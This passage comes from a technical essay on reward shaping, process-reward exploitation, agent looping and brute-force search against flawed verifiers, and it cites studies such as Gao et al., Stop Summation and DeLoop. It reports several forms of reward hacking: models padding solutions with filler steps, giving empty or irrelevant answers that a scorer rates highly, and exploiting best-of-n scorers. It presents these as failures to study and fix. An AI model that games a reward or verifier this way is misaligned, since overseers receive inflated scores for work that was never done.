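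With discounting, a lap still yields a small shaping reward, about 0.2 for the bicycle's four-step loop at a discount of 0.99. Later laps count for less, so looping forever yields 5 in total. An agent that rides straight to the goal, where the potential is 0, also gets exactly 5 from the shaping. In general, shaping adds $-\Phi(s_0)$ to every plan that starts in $s_0$, whether the plan reaches the goal or goes on forever, so it can't change which plan is best. If a step limit cuts the run short, the shaping total also includes $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, which depends on where and when the agent stopped but not on how many laps it made.

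Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent without shaping whose initial value estimates include the potential. The potential therefore works as a hint about which states are promising, and experience can correct a bad hint.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward doesn't have this form, the best plan under the new reward may be a bad plan under the original one, unless the designer can assume more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that keep the best strategies the same in a known environment.

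Many designers do without the guarantee. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a humanoid robot learning to run, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler shaping rewards. Earlier studies that reported faster learning with potentials mostly used gridworlds or other simple systems.

The guarantee also covers only the best plan under the original reward, whatever that plan is. If OpenAI had added a potential to the Coast Runners score, circling the lagoon would still have been better than finishing, because it already scored higher. Shaping would have helped only if OpenAI had first replaced the score with a reward for finishing the race.

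### Padding a chain of reasoning

A process reward covers intermediate steps as well as the final result. For language models, it usually comes from a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of the first model's reasoning. If the trainer adds up these scores, every extra step with a positive score raises the total, so the model can increase its reward by looping to produce more steps.

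Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, saw this when they trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on competition mathematics. Leaving out a term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, the return for a solution with $K$ steps was

$$G=\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k+5\cdot\text{Correct}$$

Here $r_k$ is the score of step $k$, which is at most 1, and Correct is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. In one solution, the model wrote several sensible steps that scored above 0.9. It then added steps such as "Step ready." and "Step nothing.", which scored 0.12 and 0.13. The process reward model scored these poor steps low but still above zero, and the solution's return reached 146.42. At 0.12 each, 42 such steps add slightly more to the return than a correct answer does.

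Before training, the model solved 24.9% of the test problems. Training on correct answers alone raised this to 30.6%. When Gao and colleagues added the process reward, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data and later dropped further.

They also tested the reward by editing correct solutions. Adding nonsense steps at the end or repeating a step from the middle greatly increased the return, even though the edits didn't help solve the problem. Some repetitive solutions could still score higher than the originals after dividing the scores by the number of steps or subtracting a constant penalty per step.

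### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. Their Clip mechanism chooses a threshold $\eta$ and replaces each score with

$$r_k^{\text{clip}}=\min(r_k-\eta,\,0)$$

With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a step that scores 0.98 gets 0 and a step that scores 0.12 gets $-0.38$. No step can now raise the total, so it can't exceed 0 however many steps the model writes. Forty-two filler steps that each score 0.12 would lower it by about 16. But repeating a good step doesn't lower the total, because every copy scores above the threshold.

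Their Delta mechanism subtracts the next step's score from each step's score:

$$r_k^{\text{delta}}=\begin{cases}r_k-r_{k+1} & k<K-1\\ r_{K-1} & k=K-1\\ 0 & k=K\end{cases}$$

The last step gets no process reward because the reward for the answer already covers it. Adding up the rest gives

$$(r_1-r_2)+(r_2-r_3)+\cdots+(r_{K-2}-r_{K-1})+r_{K-1}=r_1$$

The total process reward is therefore the score of the first step, which is at most 1. Two solutions that begin with the same step and reach the same answer earn the same return, even if one contains a hundred filler steps. Delta stops the reward from favouring padding but doesn't penalise it, whereas Clip penalises padding that scores below the threshold.

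The sums telescope in both Delta and potential-based shaping, but the sign is reversed. If the potential is the score and there is no discounting, shaping gives a reward of $r_{k+1}-r_k$, which rewards an improvement from one step to the next, while Delta gives $r_k-r_{k+1}$.

After the cancelling, shaping leaves the potential of the starting point, which here is the bare question. The model can't change the question, so this remainder can't affect which solution is best. Delta instead leaves the score of the first step, which the model writes. If two solutions are correct, the one with the better-scoring first step earns more, so Delta lacks the guarantee that Ng and colleagues proved. The same is true at each later step, where the remaining return is that step's score plus the reward for the answer. This seems deliberate, since Gao and colleagues wanted the scores to influence how the model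 reasons.

With both mechanisms, accuracy on the test problems reached 31.4%, compared with 30.6% from rewarding correct answers alone. The differences were mostly this small across the six trained models, and one model did slightly worse. Clip and Delta prevented a collapse, but there is less evidence that the process reward was worth adding.

### Counting only the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blamed the collapse on adding up scores at all. They noticed that when people use process reward models to choose among finished solutions, they usually judge each solution by its worst step. Cheng and colleagues trained models on the same basis. If step $w$ has the lowest score in a solution of $n$ steps, the return from step $t$ is

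$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\ldots,r_n) & t\le w\\ 0 & t>w\end{cases}$$

An extra step can lower the minimum score or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. In practice, the method approximates the minimum by giving much more weight to low scores, so the rest of the training program can stay the same.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with summed scores collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to around 30, from 39.5 before training. The best version trained with the minimum score, without correct answers to learn from, reached 49.3, about the same as the 48.3 from rewarding correct answers alone.

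Models still found ways to exploit the process reward model. When the step scores were summed, they learned to plan without solving anything, because planning steps scored higher than calculations. One model, asked to evaluate a trigonometric expression, wrote seven steps with headings about which identities to use and never put in a number.

Other exploits used fewer steps. When the trainer's method of comparing solutions penalised those with more steps, a model stopped separating its steps with blank lines, so its whole solution counted as one step. In the most common exploit under the minimum, the model gave an empty answer or wrote something irrelevant like "Happy Birthday." The process reward model scores text from left to right, so it gives a harmless opening a high score even when nothing follows. This began at about training step 270, and every run that relied on the process reward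 alone eventually ended this way.

Cheng and colleagues prevented this by supplying correct answers for a tenth of the problems, which raised the average score to 53.3. But another run, with doubled process rewards on Qwen2.5-7B, collapsed even though it also used some correct answers. For 360 steps, the verifier rejected every long, repetitive response. At step 361, some of these responses started to contain the right answer. The verifier checked only the answer, so they earned the full reward despite their repetition. By step 365, accuracy and rewards were falling sharply.

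This case is much closer than the bicycle or the boats to a correct end state reached by looping, and it did a lot of damage. Cheng and colleagues tried giving no reward to responses with a lot of repeated text, but that didn't help much because the model learned to repeat itself in different words.

### Repeated critiques and unfinished videos

Limiting the total reward doesn't always stop repetition. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to compare two answers and explain its choice in a written critique. The model received rewards for choosing correctly and for writing critiques that resembled those of human reviewers.

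At first, they measured recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. An extra point can't lower recall, so the model wrote far too many of them, and its benchmark results got worse. They then switched to the F1 score, which also falls when the model makes points that the human didn't. After long training, the model repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its reward for the right choice fell.

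Their reward had a fixed maximum for each response, so the model couldn't have earned a little more for every copy. More likely, the repetition made the scorer overestimate how much of the response was relevant. If one of a model's three points matches the human's, a third of its points are relevant. If the model repeats that point nine more times and the scorer counts every copy, the share rises to ten out of twelve. Wang and colleagues responded by instructing the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

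Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in agents that use tools. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers, with a second model scoring every turn. They compared each score with the scores at the same turn in other attempts, then added the result, at a fixed weight of 0.5, to the credit for the final video.

| Training | Tool calls per run | Runs stopped by a budget | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
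| None | 61.4 | 1.5% | 0.284 |
| Final result only | 52.2 | 0.3% | 0.413 |
| Fixed process reward | 165.8 | 44.1% | 0.334 |
| Process reward reduced to zero | 99.5 | 6.2% | 0.447 |

With the fixed process reward, the model kept calling tools to gather evidence and often ran out of budget before it submitted anything. After training update 30 of 50, the process reward kept rising while the reward for the result fell. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model overused habits that had helped it early on, such as inspecting the footage.

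The credit assignment may also have contributed. An inspection that looks sensible on its own earns process credit for that turn, even if it is one of the calls that use up the budget. Only the reward for the final result accounts for a failure to finish.

Zhao and colleagues got better results by reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. This cut the number of tool calls, though the model still made nearly twice as many as the one trained on results alone. Some of the extra calls were probably useful. The longest type of task involves adding sound and transitions to a rough edit. On these tasks, training on results alone scored 0.201, while even the fixed process reward scored 0.239 and the reduced one scored 0.293.

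## Why do language-model agents loop when nothing pays them to?

The circling boats and the padded maths solutions looped because looping raised a reward. Language-model agents also loop in ordinary use, where nobody scores their steps and a repeated call only uses up time and tokens. The causes are partly in the model and partly in the program that runs it.

### Counting exact repeats

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied this in *DeLoop*, mainly on CodeGym, a benchmark that turns coding problems into tasks for agents with tools. In one task, the agent has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool finds the next unvisited server, and another marks a server as visited. An agent running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, made the same search three times and got the same coordinates each time, because it hadn't marked that server as visited. It later marked the server and moved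 on.

Their detector compares each step with all the earlier ones. Let $a_t$ be the tool call at step $t$ and $o_t$ the observation it returns. The signature of the step is $x_t=(\kappa(a_t),o_t)$, where the function $\kappa$ removes differences in spacing and argument order. The detector sets $s_t=1$ and counts the step as a looping action if $x_t$ is already in $\{x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1}\}$. Otherwise it sets $s_t=0$. The observation has to match exactly, so running a test again after editing the code doesn't count if the result has changed. The loop rate is the percentage of runs with at least one looping action, so it measures how common loops are but not how long they last.

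This rule's strictness seems justified. Chen and colleagues also counted near-duplicates, such as calls to the same tool with slightly different arguments. When Qwen3-8B had its full history, these calls were more common in tasks it solved than in tasks it failed, so a detector that flagged them would often flag sensible exploration.

CodeGym scores only the answer that the agent submits. On average across six Qwen and Gemini models, weighted equally, 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without a loop. About four in ten looping runs therefore ended with the right answer, like run B with its forty lookups, and received full marks under outcome grading. The rate varied widely between models. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 15% of its looping runs and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 59%. Some of the successful runs may have wasted only one call.

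### Losing the record of a call

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so many agents compress their history as a run gets longer. In the main CodeGym tests, this happened whenever the history passed 4,096 tokens. The program kept the instructions, the task and the six most recent messages, and the model wrote a summary to replace everything in between.

Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history and in 57.3% with summaries. When the program summarised at 2,048 tokens instead, the rate was 64.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 33.1% to 61.9% on the same set of tasks, so the increase doesn't occur only because longer tasks get more compression. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception and looped in about 44% of runs with or without summaries.

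To test whether the missing record caused the repeats, Chen and colleagues reconstructed 300 histories that each stopped just before the agent's next action. They made two versions of each history, one with the agent's most recent call and its result and one without them. The agent immediately repeated the call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% of the time without it. Nothing else differed between the versions, so this is good evidence that losing the record causes repeats.

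They also tested what the record has to contain, at 150 points where the agent had looped. When the history showed the call as proposed but not run, the agent made it 73.9% of the time, about as often as before it had ever run it. A full record of the call and its result reduced this to 16.5%. In a similar test, a one-line summary of the call and its result worked almost as well as the original text.

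But losing the record can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B still looped in 29.0% of runs when nothing was missing. Even with summaries, 25.2% of runs repeated a call that was still verbatim in the agent's context. Asking for summaries with an explicit ledger of past actions didn't help either, and 62.7% of those runs looped. Small chances of a repeat also add up over a run. If an agent had a 3.3% chance of repeating itself at each step, independently of the other steps, about a third of twelve-step runs would contain a loop.

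### Why a model repeats what it can see

Research on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, suggests some reasons. These models sometimes write the same text over and over. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested several open models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 words or word fragments appeared at least 20 times.

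Looping was most common at low temperature. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. At temperature zero, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it had learned to imitate, looped in only 4%. If the small model had learned to imitate QwQ-32B perfectly, it would loop just as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause.

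They describe two ways in which such errors produce loops. In one, the step that makes progress is hard to learn and a step that goes back is easy. Suppose the training examples go back with probability $p$ and otherwise take the correct step forward, but the student can't tell which of $n$ possible steps is correct. The student fits the examples best by spreading the remaining probability evenly:

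$$P(\text{go back})=p,\qquad P(\text{each step forward})=\frac{1-p}{n}$$

With $p=0.3$ and $n=5$, each of the five forward steps has a probability of 0.14, while going back has a probability of 0.3. At temperature zero the student therefore always goes back, even though its examples went forward 70% of the time.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this by training a small model to find its way through a graph with five branches. At temperature zero, the model mostly moved back and forth between the start and the point where the branches meet. It reached the goal in about 5% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from picking a branch at random. With shorter branches, the right choice was easier to learn and the loops almost disappeared.

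The other mechanism can cause looping even when no step is hard. When several options are equally good, a trained model still slightly favours some of them, and it tends to favour the same ones each time it returns to the choice. Something similar happened when a model worked on a contest problem about numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction and started again, then made the same mistake several more times.

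Repetition also reinforces itself, because a model becomes more confident of repeating a passage after it has done so a few times. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) adds that the ideas start repeating before the words do, so a detector for exact repeats will often catch the loop late. Its evidence for this comes mainly from DeepSeek and Qwen models doing arithmetic and recursive reasoning.

Tool calls could loop for the same reason, since repeating a lookup is easy and working out what to do next is often hard. Raising the temperature, the usual remedy for repeated text, reduced looping in the reasoning models, though their answers often stayed longer than necessary. It doesn't seem to help with tool calls. When Chen and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B's temperature from zero to 0.7 on CodeGym with summaries, the loop rate rose from 57.3% to 63.3%. That was a single run of 300 tasks, so the increase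 may be partly noise, but there was no sign of the expected fall.

The environment can also keep a loop going. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, gave models a mechanical puzzle with four movable parts, some of which lock others in place. If a model tries to move a locked part, nothing changes, so it sees nothing new that would prompt a different move.

In a simulation with GPT-4o, Zenkri and Brock sometimes told the model the opposite of what its action had done. With accurate reports, the model solved the puzzle in 23.3% of trials. When 40% of the reports were false, it succeeded 2.85 times as often, and repeated sequences of three or more actions became about 26% less common. Results got worse again when the share of false reports rose further. False reports can't have taught the model how the puzzle works, so they may have helped by interrupting its loops. Zenkri and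 Brock call this only a candidate explanation and note that their models are no longer the state of the art.

### Training an agent on its own loops

Many loops end when the agent eventually does something else. Chen and colleagues use this to train the agent without any correct answers. For each looping action at step $t$, they look for the first later action that is neither a loop nor the same call:

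$$t'=\min\{u>t:\ s_u=0,\ \kappa(a_u)\neq\kappa(a_t)\}$$

This gives a pair of actions for the same history $x$, with the later action $y^+=a_{t'}$ preferred over the looping action $y^-=a_t$. In the server task, $y^-$ is the repeated search and $y^+$ is the call that marks the server as visited. If the agent never leaves the loop, there is no pair.

They then train the model with direct preference optimisation, a standard method for learning from such pairs. For any action $y$, let $q(y)$ be the probability that the model in training gives to $y$ after the history $x$, divided by the probability that the original model gives to it. Training then minimises

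$$\mathcal L=\log\left(1+\left[\frac{q(y^-)}{q(y^+)}\right]^{\beta}\right)$$

The exponent $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to the ratio. The loss falls as the preferred action becomes more likely relative to the looping one. Failed runs can supply useful pairs, and they produced 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B.

Training on these pairs cut Qwen3-8B's loop rate under summarisation from 57.3% to 6.1%. The average run fell from 15.00 steps to 4.67, and tokens per task fell by almost half. The choice of pairs mattered. A similar amount of training on random pairs of actions from the agent's own runs didn't reduce looping. Imitating only the preferred actions left the loop rate at 37.7%.

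Chen and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a penalty for every looping action, which reduced the rate to 15.0%. With a single loop-based reward at the end of each run, the rate was still 47.3%. A penalty on each step identifies the actions to avoid, which a single reward for the whole run doesn't do.

The training seems to work mostly by suppressing repeats. Chen and colleagues put the trained model back at 250 points where an agent had looped. The model repeated the looping action 6.0% of the time, down from 15.6% before training, but it was no more likely to choose the action that had originally ended the loop. It submitted a final answer 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%, so some of the reduction in steps came from answering sooner.

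That isn't the only reason looping declined. Among steps five to nine of the runs that reached them, the share of looping actions fell from 22.3% to 4.1%. But the trained agent also made fewer useful repeats, the ones that return new information, which fell from 10.6% of steps to 5.8%. In one variant with a higher learning rate, the loop rate was only 0.7%, but the agent averaged 1.6 steps, which left few chances to loop, and it solved fewer tasks.

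A simpler approach is to have the program block repeats. Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that refuses to run a call the agent has already made and returns the earlier result with a warning. The agent still proposed such a call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker, and used about as many tokens as before. Loops among the calls that ran fell to 5.7%. A log of executed calls would therefore show few loops, even though the agent tried to repeat calls about as often as before.

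### Do loops make agents fail?

Looping runs fail more often, but hard tasks could cause both the loops and the failures. Pipis and colleagues found that harder problems produced more loops in most of the models they tested. For OpenThinker3-1.5B, the loop rate at temperature zero was 51% on hard problems and 13% on easy ones.

In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) examined 120 runs by three agents that fix software bugs. In failed runs by one agent, RepairAgent, 11.3% of consecutive pairs of actions were repeats, compared with 5.3% in successful runs. For AutoCodeRover, the figures were 7.3% and zero. Each agent had only about ten successful runs, and Bouzenia and Pradel say their analysis doesn't establish causality.

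Removing the loops is a better test. The training by Chen and colleagues did this for five models, all with summarised histories:

| Model | Loop rate before | Loop rate after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% | 6.1% | 25.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% | 26.0% | 49.7% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% | 12.3% | 45.1% | 52.3% |
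| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% | 12.9% | 37.7% | 44.8% |

After training, the two smallest models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, almost stopped looping but were hardly any better at the tasks. On 164 of the 300 tasks, the trained Qwen3-8B averaged no more than four steps. Across those tasks, it averaged 2.7 steps and the original version averaged 13.0, but both succeeded in 30.1% of runs.

Other changes to Qwen3-8B also suggest that loops weren't its main problem. The higher temperature made it loop more but raised its success rate from 25.1% to 29.3%. The blocker stopped nearly all repeated calls from running, but the success rate barely changed, at 25.3%. The blocker result is weaker evidence because a refused call still used up one of the agent's thirty turns.

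The other three models improved by between 5.6 and 7.2 points. They started with higher success rates than the two smallest models, so perhaps they were better able to use the turns they saved. Qwen3-32B also improved when it had its full history, from 46.3% to 51.3%, so the training can help even without summaries. But the training also had effects besides reducing loops, such as making Qwen3-8B answer sooner, and the results don't show how much each effect contributed. Loops probably kept the more capable models from solving some tasks, while for Qwen3-8B they were mostly a sign that it couldn't solve the task.

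### Programs that let an agent run forever

In all the CodeGym tests, the program ended a run after thirty turns, even if the model was still looping. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for programs without an effective limit. They define an infinite agentic loop as a feedback path that keeps triggering model calls, tools or other agents without an effective stopping condition.

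One example comes from Bisheng, an open-source project. The program calls a model and checks why its output stopped. If the output contains a web search request, the program adds the request and a tool message to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends only when the output contains no tool requests. The program sets no limit on the number of searches or the total time, and the conversation gets longer on every pass.

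This program may well work most of the time, since usually nothing prompts the model to keep searching. Hou and colleagues count it as a failure because its only exit depends on the model's output. If the model tends to repeat searches, or a user's input leads it to keep searching, the program has no other way to stop.

The same kind of gap can appear when a program retries after an error. In another project, a program asks a model for a plan and tries again whenever it can't read the reply or rejects the plan. If the model keeps producing unreadable plans, the program keeps retrying, and every attempt costs money.

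Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a tool that finds these paths by analysing source code without running it, and applied it to 6,549 Python projects with language-model agents. It reported 74 possible cases. After reading the code, they confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects, about 0.7% of those scanned. IAL-Scan misses some cases, and a later check found seven more. The count measures how many programs could run without a limit, not how often any of them has done so.

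An infinite agentic loop also needn't contain any looping actions in the sense of Chen and colleagues, since an agent could search for something new on every pass and still never stop. An agent can also repeat a lookup forty times inside a program with a good limit. Hou and colleagues leave out cases where the agent merely makes no progress, because this doesn't show up in the code. Run B needs only a model that repeats itself, while Run E, which never stops checking the booking, needs both a model that keeps checking and a program that lets it continue.

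### What a step limit can do

Most agent frameworks let developers cap the number of turns, but a cap only works if it covers everything that repeats. Suppose an agent may take ten turns per attempt, and the program starts a new attempt whenever the last one fails. The total number of turns is then unlimited. If the program also stops after five attempts, the agent can take at most fifty turns. Hou and colleagues recommend limiting turns, retries, time and the size of the conversation.

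A cap like this limits how many calls a run can make, but the count doesn't depend on whether the agent has finished, is stuck or is one call away from finishing. With a limit of fifty calls, run E would change the booking in the first four and use the other forty-six to check it. A lower limit would waste fewer calls but cut off more of the slow runs that would have finished.

A cut-off that reacts to loops can also end an attempt too early. When Chen and colleagues ended each attempt as soon as a detector judged the agent to be stuck, Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 25.1% to 21.7%. This was again a single run of 300 tasks, but the drop fits with the finding that many agents get out of their loops.

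An agent can have the right answer and still not know when to stop. In one run that Bouzenia and Pradel describe, RepairAgent declared at its fifth iteration that its fix had worked and all the tests had passed. It then tried to refine the fix but submitted an empty one, and at the next iteration it said that the bug was still there. It continued until iteration 38, although it had the correct patch by iteration 6. RepairAgent's limit of forty iterations would have prevented almost none of the extra iterations.

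Training an agent to stop sooner doesn't necessarily give it this skill either. After training on loops, Qwen3-8B submitted answers much earlier but still failed about three quarters of its tasks. To stop at the right time, the agent in run E would have to compare the booking with the customer's request. The program could make this comparison instead, if someone had written a check for that kind of request.

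## When is brute-force search an acceptable way to succeed?

Brute-force search, like the guessing of booking references in run C, has a better reputation than looping, and some famous successes in AI relied on it. In 1997 a chess computer used massive, deep search to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) recalls that this dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had been trying to build human understanding of the game into their programs. He draws the same lesson from 70 years of AI research, that general methods that can use more computation end up far ahead. His main reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper, so researchers soon have much more of it than they planned for.

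The objection to brute force is even weaker in mathematics. If a computer has checked every step of a proof, the proof is valid no matter how many failed attempts came before it.

Chess and proof search meet three conditions that make brute force acceptable. The verifier is sound, since the rules of chess settle who has won and a proof checker almost never accepts a bad proof. Failed attempts harm nobody, because a chess computer explores bad moves in memory and plays only the move it chooses. Enough computing power was also available for the search. An agent that meets all three conditions can guess as much as it likes, but many agents don't, often because the verifier is flawed.

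### What happens when the verifier accepts wrong answers

Suppose that on each try, an agent has probability $p$ of producing a right answer that the verifier accepts, and probability $q$ of producing a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. Otherwise the verifier rejects the answer and the agent tries again. To succeed on try $k$, the agent needs $k-1$ rejections followed by a right answer, which has probability $(1-p-q)^{k-1}p$. Adding this up over $N$ tries gives

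$$P(\text{right answer})=\frac{p}{p+q}\left[1-(1-p-q)^N\right]$$

The part in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. The fraction $p/(p+q)$ is the share of accepted answers that are right. More tries bring the part in brackets closer to 1 but don't change the fraction.

| | $p$ | $q$ | Something accepted within 100 tries | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
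| Weak agent, flawed verifier | 0.01 | 0.02 | 95% | 33% |
| Weak agent, sound verifier | 0.01 | 0 | 63% | 100% |
| Strong agent, flawed verifier | 0.5 | 0.02 | nearly 100% | 96% |

In the first row, the agent almost always reports success, but it returns a right answer only 32% of the time. With a sound verifier, the same agent would find a right answer 63% of the time. The flawed verifier accepts wrong answers, which ends many searches that would have succeeded later.

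The third row has the same $q$, but the agent is right so often that it rarely submits a wrong answer for the verifier to accept. The danger comes from combining a flawed verifier with an agent that is mostly guessing.

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) proves the same formula for a system that generates all $N$ candidates and picks an accepted one at random. Such a system gains nothing by continuing after the first acceptance. On a set of programming problems, stopping there saved 5% to 25% of the budget with about the same success rate.

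Verifiers also reject right answers. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that checkers for maths benchmarks often accept only some of the valid responses. This lowers $p$, so the agent needs more tries. If $q$ is above zero, it also lowers the share of accepted answers that are right.

### Writing programs until one passes

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan made this argument about language models in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) and tested it on code. At the time, some researchers hoped that a weak, cheap model could match a strong one by retrying until its program passed the tests.

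The experiment used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. Each task comes with a few tests, and other researchers had already written much larger sets of tests for them. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and the larger sets to decide whether a program was correct. They collected at least 200 programs from each model per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task, then checked how many of the programs that passed the original tests were correct.

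The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. In one task, the model had to return only the positive numbers from a list. One accepted program also converted decimals to whole numbers, which the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers. For some weak models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single try. Those models can't match GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

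Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many tries are worth making if a wrong program does some damage. They counted a correct program as a gain of 1, varied the penalty for a wrong one, and assumed that the tries themselves were free. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models they tested this way. In a mathematical model based on the same data, a penalty of 10 made it better for almost every model not to attempt the task.

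In the formula, extra tries never make the accepted answers worse, but in practice they can, because real tasks vary in difficulty. In the figures that Stroebl and colleagues give for Llama 3.1 8B, about 58% of the tasks are easy, and the model gets them right 87% of the time. It gets the hard ones right 13% of the time. The tests accept a quarter of the wrong programs, so a try at a hard task has a 13% chance of producing a correct program and a 22% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. The model gets most easy tasks past the tests on its first try, and by the third try 97% of the remaining tasks are hard. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the third try does more harm than good on average.

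These numbers depend on the model. For the Code Llama and Command families, wrong acceptances increased much more slowly with the number of tries, so the best limit was much higher. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain this difference. The gap between weak and strong models came largely from tasks with poor tests, so writing better tests may help more than strictly limiting tries.

### Answers that took many tries

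Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found a similar pattern in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before the verifier accepted one, and asked human experts to recheck a sample of the accepted solutions. The experts rejected 28% of the solutions that took two attempts, 35% of those that took three or four, and 49% of those that took five to eight.

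A simple calculation shows why. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong solution, and suppose the verifier accepts one solution in $N$ on a given problem. Under the definitions that Rao and colleagues use, the share of accepted solutions that are wrong is then

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}\,(N-1)$$

This holds as long as $1/N$ is at least $\epsilon$, because the verifier would accept a fraction $\epsilon$ of solutions even if all of them were wrong. With $\epsilon=0.05$, the share of accepted solutions that are wrong is 5% when half of the solutions pass and 37% when one in eight does. An acceptance after many failures is therefore weaker evidence of a correct solution than an acceptance on the first try, and an evaluator who records only the final verdict loses this information.

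Rao and colleagues are especially worried about lucky guesses, in which the final answer is right but the reasoning is flawed. Such solutions can do further harm if they become training data. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on solutions found within two attempts, it averaged 21.7 on five maths benchmarks. Allowing sixteen attempts tripled the number of training examples, but the average fell to 20.7. The gap is small, and flawed reasoning may not be the only cause, because a solution that a model almost never produces is also harder for it to learn.

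### Would more checking help?

When a verifier is flawed, checking each answer several times helps if the checks make different mistakes. If two independent checks each accept 10% of wrong answers, only 1% of wrong answers would pass both.

In practice, judges often make the same mistakes. Iyengar examined how eight language models judged 11,015 wrong answers to competition maths problems. At least six of the eight accepted a third of these answers. Replacing a single call with a majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges slightly raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers, from 50.7% to 53.4%. But on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, voting reduced wrong acceptances, and nine calls improved the final success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points. Repeated checking can therefore be worth the extra calls, but someone has to measure whether it is.

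Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people and left open what would happen with tests written by a model. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied model-written tests on programming tasks with a false premise. The system used these tests to choose among 64 programs per task. When a correct program was available, increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 didn't change how often the system chose a wrong one on one benchmark, and reduced it by about 2.6 percentage points on the other. This is probably because the tests contain the same error as the programs, so adding more tests mostly repeats the error.

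Iyengar also found that when GPT-4o wrote a wrong program on HumanEval, the program passed the original tests 31% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the much weaker Vicuna-7B. This can be true alongside the seemingly opposite result from Stroebl and colleagues because the two measure different things. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. Then $q=0.1\times0.31=0.031$, and 97% of its accepted programs are right. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, then $q=0.9\times0.015=0.0135$, and only 88% of its accepted programs are right. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, but each is more likely to pass the tests, so a verifier that worked well for one model may need retesting on a stronger one.

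### Choosing the highest score

Many verifiers give a score instead of a yes or no. In best-of-$n$ selection, a system generates $n$ candidates, scores them, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Here extra candidates can make the result worse even on a single task.

Suppose a scorer rates ordinary answers fairly, up to 90 points, but gives 100 points to a certain kind of nonsense that the model produces once in 200 answers. With five candidates, the nonsense turns up about 2% of the time, and choosing the best of the others improves on taking the first. With 500 candidates, it turns up 92% of the time and wins whenever it does. As the number of candidates grows, quality therefore rises and then falls, while the winning score keeps going up.

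Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is a form of reward hacking that needs no training, because selecting the highest-scoring candidate is enough to exploit a flaw in the score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the rise and fall as characteristic of best-of-$n$. Even when the flaw is less dramatic than in the example, the highest of many imperfect scores tends to belong to a candidate whose error happened to be large and favourable. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that, in models that control robots, the selected actions increasingly had scores that were too high as the number of candidates grew.

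One remedy is to choose at random among the candidates while favouring those with high scores, so that a single overestimate doesn't determine the choice on its own. In the robot study this helped only modestly. *From Curiosity to Caution* proposes a more pessimistic way of choosing, and reports that its results kept improving as $n$ grew.

Best-of-$n$ can still work well. Iyengar compared it, using a score that combines several weak verifiers, with acceptance by judges. On the maths problems, picking the highest-scoring answer was correct 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA it was correct only about 43% of the time, which was worse than asking one judge once. With very many candidates, the result depends on how often the scorer's top-ranked candidates are correct, and its average accuracy is a poor guide to that.

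### A valid proof at any price

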